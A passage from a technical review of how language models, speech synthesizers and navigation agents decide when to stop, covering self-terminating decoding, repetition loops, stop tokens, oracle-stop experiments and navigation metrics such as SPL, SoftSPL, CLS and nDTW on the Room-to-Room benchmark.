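The network computes each s from its hidden state, and no s can exceed 1 − ε, where ε is a small number the designer chooses. The product of these values shrinks with every token, so the probability of ending rises toward one. With ε = 0.001, it passes one half within about 700 tokens, after which even greedy search has to stop. With ε = 0.0001, that can take about 6,900 tokens, and a few outputs still reached the 1,500-token limit.

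For GPT-2, this reduced the share of non-terminating outputs from 37.9% to zero, but the model got worse at predicting text. Its perplexity rose from 20.9 to 27.3. (A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones.)

*A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model* (Choi, Cho and Lee, 2022) attributes this loss to the rule that the probability of ending can never fall. If the training data contains both "I am a boy" and "I am a boy, and you are a girl", the probability of ending after "boy" should be about one half. If the sentence continues, the probability should then drop to almost zero, which the rule forbids. The paper's version instead sets a minimum probability of 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ, which rises slowly towards one, and lets the probability rise or fall above it.

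With ε = 0.00001, their GPT-2 had a perplexity of 20.69, about the same as the ordinary model's 20.72. But 23% of its greedy outputs ran past 1,000 tokens, compared with 27% for the ordinary model, a difference well within the variation between training runs. The guaranteed minimum probability of stopping is only about 1% after 1,000 tokens and doesn't reach one half until about 69,000, while GPT-2 can handle only 1,024. Raising ε to 0.0005 cut the share of outputs that ran past 1,000 tokens to 7% but raised perplexity to 21.63. The guarantee holds, but it is of little practical use at the setting that preserves the model's quality. With top-2 sampling, the ordinary model finished every output within 1,000 tokens.

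Welleck and colleagues suspected that the problem came partly from training, which teaches a model to continue human text but never shows it the consequences of its own choices. A result from speech recognition supports this. In *When Synthetic Speech Is All You Have* (2026), a model trained on correct transcripts remained confident in its next word after the speech had ended, so it invented more text. After reinforcement learning, which scores a model on its own outputs, its confidence dropped sharply at that point.

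Runaway outputs remain a problem for language models that write out long chains of reasoning. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) counted a response as looping if it contained the same sequence of 30 tokens at least 20 times. Every reasoning model tested looped on some problems, though larger models in the same family looped less. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports 48 runs of a 26-billion-parameter model on three prompts known to cause trouble. The model ended naturally in 14 runs and repeated itself until it reached the token limit in 17. In the other 17, it was still correcting itself at the limit without exact repetition, so a filter for repeated text would have missed them.

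### Speech synthesis: a stop decision 80 times a second

Speech synthesizers also need to end on time. *Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions* (Shen, Pang and colleagues, 2017) describes Tacotron 2, a Google system in which a network turns text into short frames of sound spaced 12.5 milliseconds apart. The frames have no end token, so a separate output estimates the probability that the speech is complete. The system stops at the first frame where this probability exceeds 0.5.

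A five-second sentence requires 400 such decisions, and one false "stop" cuts the sentence off. If each frame had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of a false stop, about 4% of five-second sentences would end early.

The network also has to track its position in the text. It uses attention, which weights the input characters at each frame to select what to pronounce next. Nothing forces attention to move steadily forward, so the network can skip words, repeat them, or produce unintelligible speech.

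On a test of 100 sentences, Tacotron 2 skipped words in one sentence, repeated none, and failed to find the end once, on the longest input. Shen, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Non-Attentive Tacotron*, then tested it on 354,000 sentences from the LibriTTS speech collection and 100,000 long sentences from the web. They used a speech recognizer to match the audio to the text, then measured the share of audio in stretches of over a second that matched no text, and the share of words missing from the speech. Both measures give upper limits on Tacotron 2's errors, because the recognizer also makes mistakes.

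| System | Unmatched audio, LibriTTS | Unmatched audio, web | Missing words, LibriTTS | Missing words, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacotron 2, original attention | 16.96% | 46.04% | 0.4% | 4.4% |
| Tacotron 2, steadier attention | 3.81% | 6.16% | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| Predicted durations | 0.005% | 0.011% | 0.1% | 1.1% |

The unmatched audio was typically long babbling or silence, often at the end, where the system had failed to stop. Missing words usually came from speech cut off early.

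The 17% figure can be consistent with one failure in 100 sentences because it is a share of audio, not of sentences, and a runaway sentence could last up to 120 seconds. If a normal sentence takes five seconds, fewer than one runaway per hundred sentences would produce that share. A small test can easily miss a failure that rare.

Most of the improvement came without any change to the stop output. The steadier attention tends to move forward through the text, and according to the 2020 paper, this made the end easier to predict. The system in the last row has no stop decision. Before generating any audio, it predicts how long each speech sound should last, which fixes the total length. Listeners rated its speech as natural as Tacotron 2's. The method depends on having the complete text in advance.

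Some speech models still use a separate stop output. In *GEPARD* (Pavlov, Abdurazakov and Bakashov, 2026), a synthesizer for live conversation, only about one training frame in 150 is a stop, so training gives those frames extra weight. Inputs of one or two words were particularly difficult, because models of this type tend to run on or skip words. *TigerTTS* (2026) mentions that one bad sample can still end speech early, and suggests requiring a high stop probability for several frames in a row. This would filter out isolated errors but not errors that persist across frames.

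Speech models also struggle to keep their place in repetitive text. In *Repetition, Not Length*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) tested six recent models on sentences such as "The dog was very big", with "big" repeated up to 32 times, and on sentences of the same length in which no word followed itself. With six or more repetitions, the models produced the right number of words in 18.2% of cases, compared with 94.3% for the sentences without repetition. Some outputs stopped early and others looped. The researchers also tested four of the models on longer sentences. When the text had 128 repetitions, the median output had 17.

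Borodin and colleagues gave another model, F5-TTS, the correct total duration. This raised its share of correct outputs from 43.3% to 76.7% when there were fewer than 12 repetitions. With 12 or more, the share stayed at 16.7%, so the model was getting the content wrong even when it ended at the right time.

### What learning to end does to the rest of the model

Researchers can separate these two abilities with an experiment this report calls an oracle stop, which replaces the learned stop decision with a perfect one and leaves everything else unchanged. Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) used an oracle stop in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* to test whether learning to end makes a network worse at writing long outputs. They trained networks in pairs, one with end tokens in its training data and one without, and tested both on sequences longer than any in training.

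Their first task used strings of nested brackets of two types, such as "([])". To close a bracket correctly, the network has to remember the type of the last bracket still open. The test strings were about ten times as long as the training strings. The score was the share of closing positions where the network strongly favoured the right type, averaged over different distances between the opening and closing brackets.

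| Maximum nesting depth | Trained with end token | Trained without |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.96 |

A possible reason is that learning to predict the end tied the network's memory of the brackets to its position in the string. In both networks, the hidden states formed clusters, one for each combination of open brackets. In the network that had learned to end, the states also drifted from one side of each cluster to the other as the string got longer. Beyond the training lengths, they piled up at the edge or left the clusters, and the network began to choose the wrong brackets.

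The training data strongly encouraged the network to track position. At depth 4, every training string had between 88 and 116 brackets. All the brackets could be closed many times before the string reached that length, but it never ended at those points, so the network could not predict the end from closed brackets alone. A task with a visible sign of completion might not have the same effect.

In the second task, SCAN, the networks translate commands into sequences of actions. For example, "walk left twice" becomes turn left, walk, turn left, walk. The networks trained on sequences up to a certain length and then had to produce longer ones, up to 48 actions.

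| Network and longest training output | With end token, own stop | With end token, oracle stop | Without end token, oracle stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 22 actions | 16% | 18% | 61% |
| LSTM, 30 actions | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Transformer, 22 actions | 0% | 53% | 58% |
| Transformer, 30 actions | 9% | 78% | 89% |

The Transformer's main problem was deciding when to stop, since an oracle stop raised its accuracy from 0% to 53% in the harder version. In that version, an oracle stop barely helped the LSTM that had learned to end its output, but the gain was 43 points larger for the LSTM that had never learned to. Once the end token became the most probable output of the LSTM that had learned to end, its hidden state got stuck in one region. When forced to continue, it tended to repeat its last action or add unrelated ones.

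In German-English translation, removing the end token from training made no consistent difference. Newman and colleagues suspect that real sentences contain other clues to their length, which the networks learn with or without the token. *Long-Form Speech Generation with Spoken Language Models* (2024) describes such a clue in audio. An early model without an end token, trained on four minutes of speech, still degraded into noise or silence after about four and a half, because the encoding of the audio had revealed how much of the recording was left. Removing the end token is therefore not enough if the training data still shows where the end is.

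A network that never learned to end its output needs something else to stop it. For the brackets, Newman and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from the network's hidden state whether the string could end. For networks trained without end tokens, the classifier was right 92% to 100% of the time on the long strings. They suggest that a better stopping rule for other tasks might track which parts of the input the output has covered, instead of counting tokens.

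### A countdown inside a small network

*Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models* (Dräger, 2026) examined how a network determines when to stop. The network read eight symbols and an instruction to copy them two, three or four times, then had to write the copies followed by an end token. It received no input while writing, not even its own output, so its hidden state had to contain everything it needed to stop at the right point.

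Small recurrent networks with 128 hidden units learned the task almost perfectly. Their hidden states depended on how much was left to write, and hardly at all on how much they had written. For example, a network has two copies left after finishing either two of four or one of three. Hidden states from such matched cases were on average about a sixth as far apart as states that differed by one remaining copy.

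Dräger tested by intervention whether a pattern in the hidden state affects stopping or is only a by-product. He used one set of sequences to learn a transformation that moves a hidden state to where it would be with one copy fewer remaining. He applied it once, between two copies of a new sequence, and let the unchanged network continue. The network ended exactly one copy early, with every symbol correct, in 94.4% of new cases. When he only added an average shift to the hidden state, the figure was 72.8%. A transformation learned from mismatched sequences never produced a correct output.

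The intervention came at least eight steps before the new end, so it changed a countdown already running, not just the end token's score at the last step.

Linear state-space models, another type of recurrent network, learned the same task differently. Their hidden state works like 64 clock hands turning at different speeds. The hands' effects on the end token mostly cancel out while the model is copying and add together when it should stop. Turning each hand by a separate random angle left almost all the copied symbols correct, but the models then stopped at the intended step less than 5% of the time.

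This small task is useful because the correct stopping point is always known, and a researcher can change the hidden state and see exactly what follows. The experiment shows that ordinary next-token training can produce an internal countdown that controls when the output ends, but not that networks generally use one. The two types of network differed, and the recurrent networks also varied among themselves. When Dräger trained five more of them on one to six copies, four learned the task, but only two of those had the same organization at every count. Because every sequence had eight symbols, the results also can't distinguish a single count of remaining steps from separate records of the remaining copies and the position within a copy.

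A count inside the network doesn't guarantee a correct stop either. Borodin and colleagues could partly recover the requested number from the hidden states of speech models that miscounted repeated words. Dräger's networks were also told how many copies to make, but a robot looking for a sink has no such number and has to work out from what it sees whether it has arrived.

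## Navigation scoring: no success without a stop signal

In many early navigation experiments, the robot did not have to judge whether it had arrived. Zhu, Mottaghi and colleagues (2016), in *Target-driven Visual Navigation in Indoor Scenes using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed their agent a picture of its target and gave it four actions: move forward, move backward, turn left and turn right. The agent kept moving until it reached the place and angle from which the picture was taken, then received a reward of 10. Their main measure was the average number of steps this took.

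In *Visual Semantic Navigation using Scene Priors*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2018) set up two versions of a similar task, in which an agent had to find an object, such as a microwave, in a simulated room. In one version, the environment told the agent when it had arrived and ended the episode. In the other, the agent had to end the episode itself, and it earned the reward only if it was within a metre of the object and facing it. They describe the second version as much more challenging. Their best agent found familiar objects in 56.7% of episodes in the rooms it had trained in, but in only 13.4% in new rooms, where acting at random succeeded 3.9% of the time.

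### The 2018 recommendation

In 2018, a working group on robot navigation (Anderson and colleagues) made a dedicated stop action its first recommendation, to keep agents from succeeding by stumbling on the goal. The group added that researchers should judge an agent's position when it takes that action, even if it was closer to the goal earlier in the episode.

An agent that never gives the stop signal has therefore failed, even if it is at the goal when time runs out. Under this rule, the eight GPT-6 Astra episodes that ended near the goal at the action limit would all have been failures.

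The rule also has practical reasons behind it. Outside a simulator, a robot has no automatic signal that it has arrived. *Visual Navigation in Real-World Indoor Environments Using End-to-End Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that a real robot without a stop action would need a separate system to detect that it had reached the goal. That system would take extra computation, and after a failure it would be unclear which of the two systems had caused it. In the paper that introduced the Room-to-Room navigation task, Anderson and colleagues add that an agent that can stop can then start another task at the goal.

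### Three scores for one route

The success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent chooses to stop within a set distance of the goal. The oracle success rate is what the success rate would have been if the agent had always stopped at the point on its path closest to the goal.

Neither rate depends on how far the agent walked. The working group therefore proposed a third measure, success weighted by path length, or SPL:

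SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

N is the number of episodes. Sᵢ is 1 if episode i succeeded and 0 if it failed, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path from the start to the goal, and pᵢ is the length of the path the agent took.

Suppose the sink is 10 metres away along a straight corridor, and a stop within 3 metres of it counts as a success, as in Room-to-Room. The table gives the scores for four attempts.

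| What the robot does | Distance walked | Success | Oracle success | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops on arrival | 10 m | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Walks 5 m past, returns and stops | 20 m | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Walks 5 m past and stops there | 15 m | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Stops 4 m short | 6 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gap between success and oracle success picks out the third robot, which reached the sink and missed the stop.

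SPL combines success and path efficiency in one number, so a low score doesn't show which is lacking. An agent that fails in half its episodes but takes the shortest path in the rest has an SPL of 0.5, and so does an agent that always succeeds but travels twice as far as necessary.

### A stop as a sign of intention

In 2020 a second working group wrote guidelines for object search, where the robot gets only the name of an object, such as "chair", and has to find one in an unfamiliar building. *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) lists four conditions for success. The robot must be somewhere it can stand, it must be close to the object (the group suggests within a metre), and the object must be visible. The robot must also take the stop action to indicate that it "believes" it has reached the object, a condition the group calls intentionality.

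The quotation marks around "believes" are theirs, and they are needed, because a lucky guess also meets the condition.

The visibility condition can weaken the link further. Batra and colleagues allow a version in which the object counts as visible if the robot could see it by turning on the spot or tilting its camera. This version suits a test of path-finding, and the 2020 Habitat challenge, a public competition, used it. But it also lets a robot succeed by stopping with its back to a chair it has never seen. The RoboTHOR challenge of the same year required the object to be in the camera's view.

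### What SPL leaves out

Batra and colleagues kept SPL as the main efficiency measure but listed several faults that they thought specialists knew about and others might not.

SPL gives every failed run a score of zero, so a robot that travels 30 metres and stops just outside the permitted distance scores the same as one that never moves. The extra distance from overrunning the goal therefore lowers the score only if the robot comes back and succeeds.

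The sharp boundary also makes the average SPL noisy. Suppose a robot follows the ideal path in each of 100 episodes, but its wheels slip, so it stops just inside the boundary half the time and just outside it the other half. Its expected SPL is 0.5, with a standard error of 0.05, so two such tests could easily differ by several percentage points even though the robot behaved almost identically in every episode.

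Turning on the spot doesn't lower SPL, because it adds no distance. A robot can spin in a full circle before every step to look for the goal and still have an SPL of 1. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) replaces distance with time. It multiplies success by T/max(C, T), where C is the time the robot took and T is the shortest time a robot that moves the same way would need. If the fastest trip takes 40 seconds and the robot spends another 40 spinning, it scores 0.5. The original version assumed a robot that can turn while driving, and *Waypoint Models for Instruction-guided Navigation in Continuous Environments* (2021) adapted it to robots that turn on the spot.

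SPL also depends on how long the test routes are. A 2-metre detour lowers the score to 0.5 on a 2-metre route but only to 0.91 on a 20-metre one, so scores from different buildings or datasets are not comparable.

An SPL of 100% can be unattainable. In *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?*, Partsey, Wijmans and colleagues (2022) wrote a planner that knew the whole map and the robot's exact position. Because the simulated robot's movements were imprecise, the planner reached an SPL of only 84%. Their trained agent, also given its exact position, had an SPL of 80% and a success rate of 99.8%. Its routes were therefore close to the best that the planner could do, even though an SPL of 80% looks mediocre against a maximum of 100%.

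### Partial credit for coming close

Scoring near misses as failures mattered most when agents did not know exactly where they were. In *Integrating Egocentric Localization for More Realistic Point-Goal Navigation Agents*, Datta, Maksymets and colleagues (2020) gave agents the goal's coordinates relative to the start and required them to stop within 0.2 metres of the goal. Success fell from 94.8% of episodes for an agent with perfect information about its own position to 9.9% for one trained without it, and SPL fell from 0.866 to 0.096.

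These numbers suggest an agent that can't navigate at all, yet on average it ended only 1.57 metres from the goal. Datta and colleagues proposed a measure called SoftSPL, which replaces success with the share of the initial distance that the agent has covered by the end:

SoftSPL = (1 − final distance / initial distance) × ℓ / max(p, ℓ)

The agent without position information scored 0.726 on this measure, against 0.865 for the agent with it. It had mainly lost the ability to tell when it had arrived. *Realistic PointGoal Navigation via Auxiliary Losses and Information Bottleneck* (2021) therefore uses SPL to measure whether an agent knows where it is, and SoftSPL to measure how well it navigates.

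However, SoftSPL is a poor replacement for the success rate. It uses the final position whether or not the agent signalled, so it drops the working group's requirement. It can also rank agents in the opposite order from the success rate. When Datta and colleagues made the robot's movements imprecise, their best learned agent without exact position information had a SoftSPL of 0.576 but succeeded in 6% of episodes. A traditional system that built a map and planned a path on it scored only 0.301 because it took long detours, but it succeeded in 70%.

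### Scoring the path as well as the end

SPL has a different fault when the robot is following directions. Someone may tell it to go through the hallway because the living room floor is wet, but SPL rewards the shortest path. *Stay on the Path* (Jain, Magalhaes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which an agent that ignores the instructions and heads straight for the goal gets a perfect SPL of 1, while an agent that stays close to the winding path in the instructions gets 0.17.

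Their alternative, coverage weighted by length score (CLS), compares the agent's path with the described one. Each point on the described path counts fully if the agent passed through it, and counts less the further away the agent stayed. CLS multiplies the average of these values, the coverage, by a second factor, which falls if the agent's path is longer or shorter than expected for that coverage. In the example, the obedient agent scores 0.87 and the other 0.23.

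CLS ignores the order in which the agent visits places. *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping* (Ilharco, Jain and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with an instruction to fetch the newspaper from the front door, leave it in the bedroom and come back. A robot that goes to the bedroom first can still get a full coverage score, even though it has not yet picked up the newspaper.

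Their measure, nDTW, matches the points of the two paths in order, choosing the matching with the smallest total distance between paired points. It then converts that total into a score between 0 and 1:

nDTW = exp(−total distance / (number of points on the described path × success distance))

Ilharco and colleagues asked nine people to imagine telling a robot to follow a given route, then to rank simulated paths by which they would prefer it to take. nDTW matched the human ranking more closely than CLS did in 162 comparisons and less closely in 46.

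The table gives scores for the same four attempts in the corridor, to show how these measures affect the stop decision. The described path is the straight line to the sink, with one point per metre.

| What the robot does | SPL | SoftSPL | CLS | nDTW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops on arrival | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Walks 5 m past, returns and stops | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Walks 5 m past and stops there | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
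| Stops 4 m short | 0 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

All three alternatives rank at least one failure above the robot that noticed its mistake, came back and stopped at the sink. CLS and nDTW rank both failures above it, because returning makes its path even less like the described one. Ilharco and colleagues also defined SDTW, which multiplies nDTW by success. SDTW gives the four robots 1, 0.47, 0 and 0, so it restores both the stop requirement and the sharp boundary.

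### A fairer comparison for a robot that has to search

The shortest path is a strange standard for object search, because only a robot that already knew where the object was could take it. *RoboTHOR* (2020) called shortest-path statistics a bit misleading for this reason. A robot looking for a sink may search sensibly by checking the bedroom before finding one in the kitchen, but the trip to the bedroom lowers its SPL.

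*STOPWATCH* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) keeps the SPL formula but replaces the shortest path as the reference length with the distance travelled by a hand-written expert program, which explores the same building from the same starting point until it can approach the object. On one benchmark, the paper's own system succeeded in 69.6% of episodes and scored 36.5% on ordinary SPL and 50.7% with the new reference.

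The change made the scores easier to interpret. All six systems scored higher with the new reference, but their ranking stayed the same on all three benchmarks. The new reference depends on the chosen expert, so a robot that searches better than the expert gets no extra credit.

### Why a guess is better than silence

Success rate and SPL give zero both to a wrong stop and to no stop at all. A robot with one action left should therefore stop, however unsure it is that it has reached the goal. If it estimates only a 5% chance that it is there, stopping gives it an expected success of 0.05, while any other action gives it zero.

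A robot with plenty of steps left may do better to keep looking, but the best choice can depend on whether it is scored by success rate or SPL. Suppose the robot has walked 10 metres straight to a basin that may be the right sink. If it isn't, the right one is 10 metres further on. A 5-metre round trip to look at the rest of the room would settle the question. Looking first maximises the success rate, because the robot then succeeds for certain. Under SPL, looking first scores 10/15 = 0.67 if this is the right sink and 20/25 = 0.80 if it isn't, while stopping immediately scores 1 or 0. Stopping immediately therefore gives a higher expected SPL once the robot is more than about 71% sure this is the right sink.

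A penalty for wrong stops would change the decision at the last step. If a correct stop earns 1 point, a wrong stop loses c points and not stopping scores 0, then stopping raises the expected score only when the probability of being right exceeds c/(1 + c). This threshold is 50% if c is 1 and 80% if c is 4. Shiryaev's alarm problem includes a penalty of this kind, but the standard navigation scores do not.

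Penalizing all failures equally doesn't discourage guessing. In one training set-up, Ilharco and colleagues gave the agent +1 for a successful episode and −1 for any other. An agent that never signals a stop then gets the same −1 as one that stops in the wrong place, so it still does better to guess at the last step.

An agent has more to lose by guessing early when a task has several goals. In *MultiON* (2020), the agent has to visit a list of objects in order and take a FOUND action at each. A wrong FOUND ends the episode, so an agent that guesses at the first object risks losing the later ones too. On its last step, the agent again loses nothing by guessing.

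An agent does not necessarily learn to guess when it is about to run out of actions. Liu and colleagues counted how 3,000 episodes ended for a model trained to imitate the exploring expert. It stopped wrongly in 690 episodes and reached the 500-action limit without stopping in another 741, where a guess on the last action could only have raised its success rate. The model had learned from demonstrations in which the expert stopped only at the object, so neither the score nor the limit had encouraged it to guess. Reinforcement learning to maximize success would reward correct guesses, so an agent trained that way could raise its success rate without getting any better at recognising the goal. Counting wrong stops and timeouts separately, as Liu and colleagues did, makes such a change visible.

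## Room-to-Room: agents that pass the goal and keep walking

Room-to-Room was the first benchmark for following written directions through real buildings the agent had not seen before. Anderson and colleagues reported a success rate and an oracle success rate for the first agents they tested on it.

### Directions through 90 buildings

The benchmark uses panoramic photographs of 90 buildings, including houses, offices, hotels and churches. The panoramas are about 2.25 metres apart, and the agent moves between neighbouring ones along the links of a navigation graph.

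Anderson and colleagues chose 7,189 routes of four to six moves, with an average length of 10 metres, and paid people online to write three sets of directions for each. The resulting 21,567 instructions average 29 words. In a typical one, the robot must climb the stairs, turn right, pass the bathroom and stop next to the bed.

The first agent had six actions. Four turned its camera by 30 degrees, "forward" moved it to the point nearest the centre of its view, and "stop" ended the episode. An agent succeeded if it stopped within 3 metres of the goal, which allowed an error of about one point on the graph. Every route was at least 5 metres long, so an agent could not succeed by stopping at the start.

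The agent was an encoder-decoder network like those used for translation, but it output actions instead of words and a stop action instead of an end-of-sequence token. At each step, the decoder also took in the current camera image.

### What training teaches about stopping after a wrong turn

Anderson and colleagues trained the network in two ways. One was teacher forcing, in which the network predicts an action at each step but the simulator always carries out the correct one. The network therefore trains only on states along the shortest route and is unprepared for the states it reaches after a wrong turn, a common problem in imitation learning.

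*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) describes the same mismatch between training and use in networks that generate text. During training, each prediction follows the true previous word, but in use it follows a word the network generated, so errors can build up quickly. The paper's remedy is to gradually replace the true words with generated ones during training.

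In student forcing, the partly trained agent samples every action from its own probabilities, and the training target is always the next action on the shortest route from its current position. Anderson and colleagues describe this as an online version of DAgger, a method from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). It suits navigation because a map always gives the best next move, even after a mistake, whereas in text generation it is much harder to say which word should follow a wrong one.

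Suppose a robot is told to leave the bedroom, turn left and stop at the sink, but it turns right. A network trained with teacher forcing has never encountered a wrong turn. Every stop in its training comes at the end of the correct route, so it can learn to stop after about five moves, or when it reaches the last phrase of the directions. Either habit works if the robot stays on the route, but after a wrong turn it makes the robot stop in the wrong room.

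Under student forcing, the correct answer in the wrong room is always to move back towards the sink, never to stop. The training can also include episodes in which the agent has walked past the sink and the correct answer is to turn round. But the simulator works out these answers from a map that the agent doesn't have. Ke, Li and colleagues point out in *Tactical Rewind* (2019) that the directions no longer apply once the agent has left the route. They found that agents trained with student forcing could still get confused and walk in loops.

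### How much of the gap comes from missed stops

The table shows the results in percent. "Seen" buildings also appeared in the training data, though with other routes.

| Agent | Buildings | Success | Oracle success | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | Seen | 27.1 | 36.7 | 9.6 |
| Student forcing | Seen | 38.6 | 52.9 | 14.3 |
| Teacher forcing | Unseen | 19.6 | 29.1 | 9.5 |
| Student forcing | Unseen | 21.8 | 28.4 | 6.6 |
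| Random | Unseen | 16.3 | 22.0 | 5.7 |
| People | Unseen (test set) | 86.4 | 90.2 | 3.8 |

In unseen buildings, agents trained with student forcing succeeded more often than those trained with teacher forcing, even though they came near the goal slightly less often. This is consistent with student forcing teaching agents to stop better. However, they also walked less, 8.4 metres on average against 10.7, so they had less opportunity to overshoot.

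An agent can pass the goal by chance, so the gap is not a direct count of missed stops. The random agent turned to a random heading, made five forward moves and ended there. It had no stop decision to get wrong, yet its gap was 5.7 points, nearly as large as the student-forced agent's 6.6. Its five moves sometimes took it through the area around the goal and beyond it.

Dividing success by oracle success doesn't fix this. When the random agent came near the goal, it ended near it 74% of the time, compared with 77% for the student-forced agent in unseen buildings and 96% for people. The random agent scored this high because it stops after five moves and every route takes four to six. These figures are therefore weak evidence that the first trained agents could recognise a goal in an unfamiliar building. Their larger problem in unfamiliar buildings was navigation, since they never came near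 the goal in over 70% of episodes.

The gap between oracle success and success also grows when an agent walks more. *Active Visual Information Gathering for Vision-Language Navigation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that can make side trips of up to four steps in every available direction before choosing each move. In unseen buildings, the average distance walked rose from 10.7 to 58.8 metres and oracle success from 58% to 89%, but success rose only from 52% to 60%, so the gap grew from 6 points to 29. Most of the additional times the agent came near the goal were on side trips, when it was gathering information and not deciding whether to end the episode.

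*GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* (2026) gives a similar warning about a much newer agent. It notes that oracle success records that the agent came near the goal, but not when it did so or why it ended elsewhere.

### Estimating progress

One fix was to make the agent estimate how much of the directions it had completed. In *Self-Monitoring Navigation Agent via Auxiliary Progress Estimation*, Ma, Lu and colleagues (2019) added an output called a progress monitor. Its training target started at 0, rose in proportion to the distance covered towards the goal, and was 1 once the agent was within 3 metres of it. The target went below 0 if the agent was further from the goal than when it started. The network made its estimate from its images, its memory and the weights showing which words of the directions it was attending to.

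During training, the estimate pushed the network to move its attention through the directions as it advanced. If the estimate dropped during a walk, the agent stepped back and tried its next most probable action. Beam search over candidate routes multiplied each action's probability by the estimate, so routes that seemed unfinished ranked lower.

The table gives the results in unseen buildings, in percent.

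| Version | Success | Oracle success |
|---|---|---|
| No progress monitor | 42 | 57 |
| Monitor in training only | 44 | 58 |
| Monitor, stepping back when the estimate falls | 46 | 60 |
| Beam search, no monitor | 49 | 68 |
| Beam search with monitor | 57 | 70 |

When the agent walked a single route, the monitor raised success by up to four points but narrowed the gap by only one, so it improved the agent's route-finding more than its stopping. In beam search, where the monitor could compare routes, it cut the gap from 19 points to 13.

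A robot can't use beam search without walking the candidate routes. When the benchmark's rules required Ma and colleagues to count every point visited during the search, their best agent had an oracle success rate of 97%, a success rate of 61% and an SPL of only 0.02.

The monitor also could not block the stop action. In one failed episode, the agent missed a left turn and eventually stopped when the monitor estimated that it had completed 16% of the directions. A rule against stopping at low estimates would have prevented that stop. In another failed episode, the agent went wrong at the stairs but followed the remaining directions and stopped near a mirror. The final estimate was much higher in that episode, so the rule might not have helped.

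### Turning back

*The Regretful Agent* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2019) replaced the fixed rule for stepping back with a learned one. The change in estimated progress since the last step determined how strongly the agent favoured going back over going forward. The agent also marked each place it had visited with the progress estimated there, and unvisited places with a value of 1 to encourage exploration. Its success rate in the test buildings was 48%, 5 points higher than that of the earlier agent without stepping back. The fixed rule had achieved the same success rate, but the learned rule produced shorter routes, raising SPL from 0.35 to 0.40.

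Both methods go back one step at a time. Ke and colleagues let the agent return to any earlier point. Their system keeps a list of every move the agent could have made but didn't, each scored by how well the route leading to it fits the directions. If the best move from the current point would take the agent to a place it has already visited, the agent is probably lost, so it goes back to take the highest-scoring move on the list.

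They added backtracking to the progress-monitor agent, which got its first action wrong 40% of the time and then succeeded in less than 30% of those episodes. Backtracking raised that success rate by more than 10 points. Over all episodes in unseen buildings, success rose from 47% to 56%, and the average route grew from 12.6 to 21.2 metres. This version still ended the episode when stop was the highest-scoring action.

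In a longer version, the agent did not decide when to stop while it was walking. It explored from 40 points, and a small network then combined six scores to choose which visited place was the goal. In unseen buildings, the agent visited the goal in 90.2% of episodes, but the network chose it in only 64.0%. Using the best single score alone gave 58.8%. The network could recognise goals in the buildings it was trained on, where it chose correctly in 90.2% of episodes.

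This is stronger evidence of a recognition problem than the gap in an ordinary walk is. The agent could compare every candidate before choosing, rather than deciding as it walked, yet in about a quarter of all episodes it visited the goal but chose another place.

### Choosing the stop after the walk

Zhao, Qi and Wu (2023), in *Mind the Gap*, found that four of the strongest navigation methods still had gaps of about 7 to 9 points on Room-to-Room. They left the navigators unchanged and trained a separate network to choose a stopping point along the finished route. The network receives the directions and the panorama from every point on the route, estimates the probability that each point is the destination, and picks the most probable one.

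Ordinary training routes all end at the goal, so the network could learn to pick the last point every time. Zhao and colleagues therefore built 396,866 artificial routes, including some that continue up to 6 metres past the goal.

The table shows results, in percent, for unseen validation buildings. SPL depends on whether the robot walks back to the chosen point or the researchers cut off the route there and ignore the rest.

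| Navigator | Success before | Success after | SPL before | SPL, walking back | SPL, cropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOP | 64 | 67 | 57 | 57 | 62 |
| SIG_HAMT | 68 | 70 | 62 | 62 | 66 |
| DUET | 72 | 75 | 60 | 60 | 65 |
| SIG_DUET | 72 | 76 | 62 | 61 | 67 |

Success rose by only one or two points on the separate test buildings. These figures are fairer because Zhao and colleagues used the validation buildings to choose which version of their network to keep.

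Choosing in hindsight is easier than stopping on arrival, because this network also sees what came after each point. If the directions end at the second doorway, it helps to know whether there was a third. The employer in the secretary problem would have the same advantage if they could interview everyone and then call back the best applicant.

If the robot walks back to the goal and stops, the success is real, but the extra distance roughly cancels the gain in SPL. The cropped scores describe something a robot couldn't do, because when it first passed the goal it had not yet seen the rest of the route. Walking back works only because walking doesn't change the building. If a robot had done something irreversible after passing the right stopping point, returning would not undo it.

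Choosing the stopping point in hindsight doesn't remove the need for a stop decision either, because the original navigator still decides when the walk ends. If it ends too early, the second network has no correct point to choose. That was the case in 19% to 29% of the validation episodes, depending on the navigator. Even with the whole walk to look at, the network closed less than half of HOP's gap, from 7.96 points to 4.56, so the remaining gap can't be due to having to decide before seeing what came next.

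### Testing the stop decision by itself

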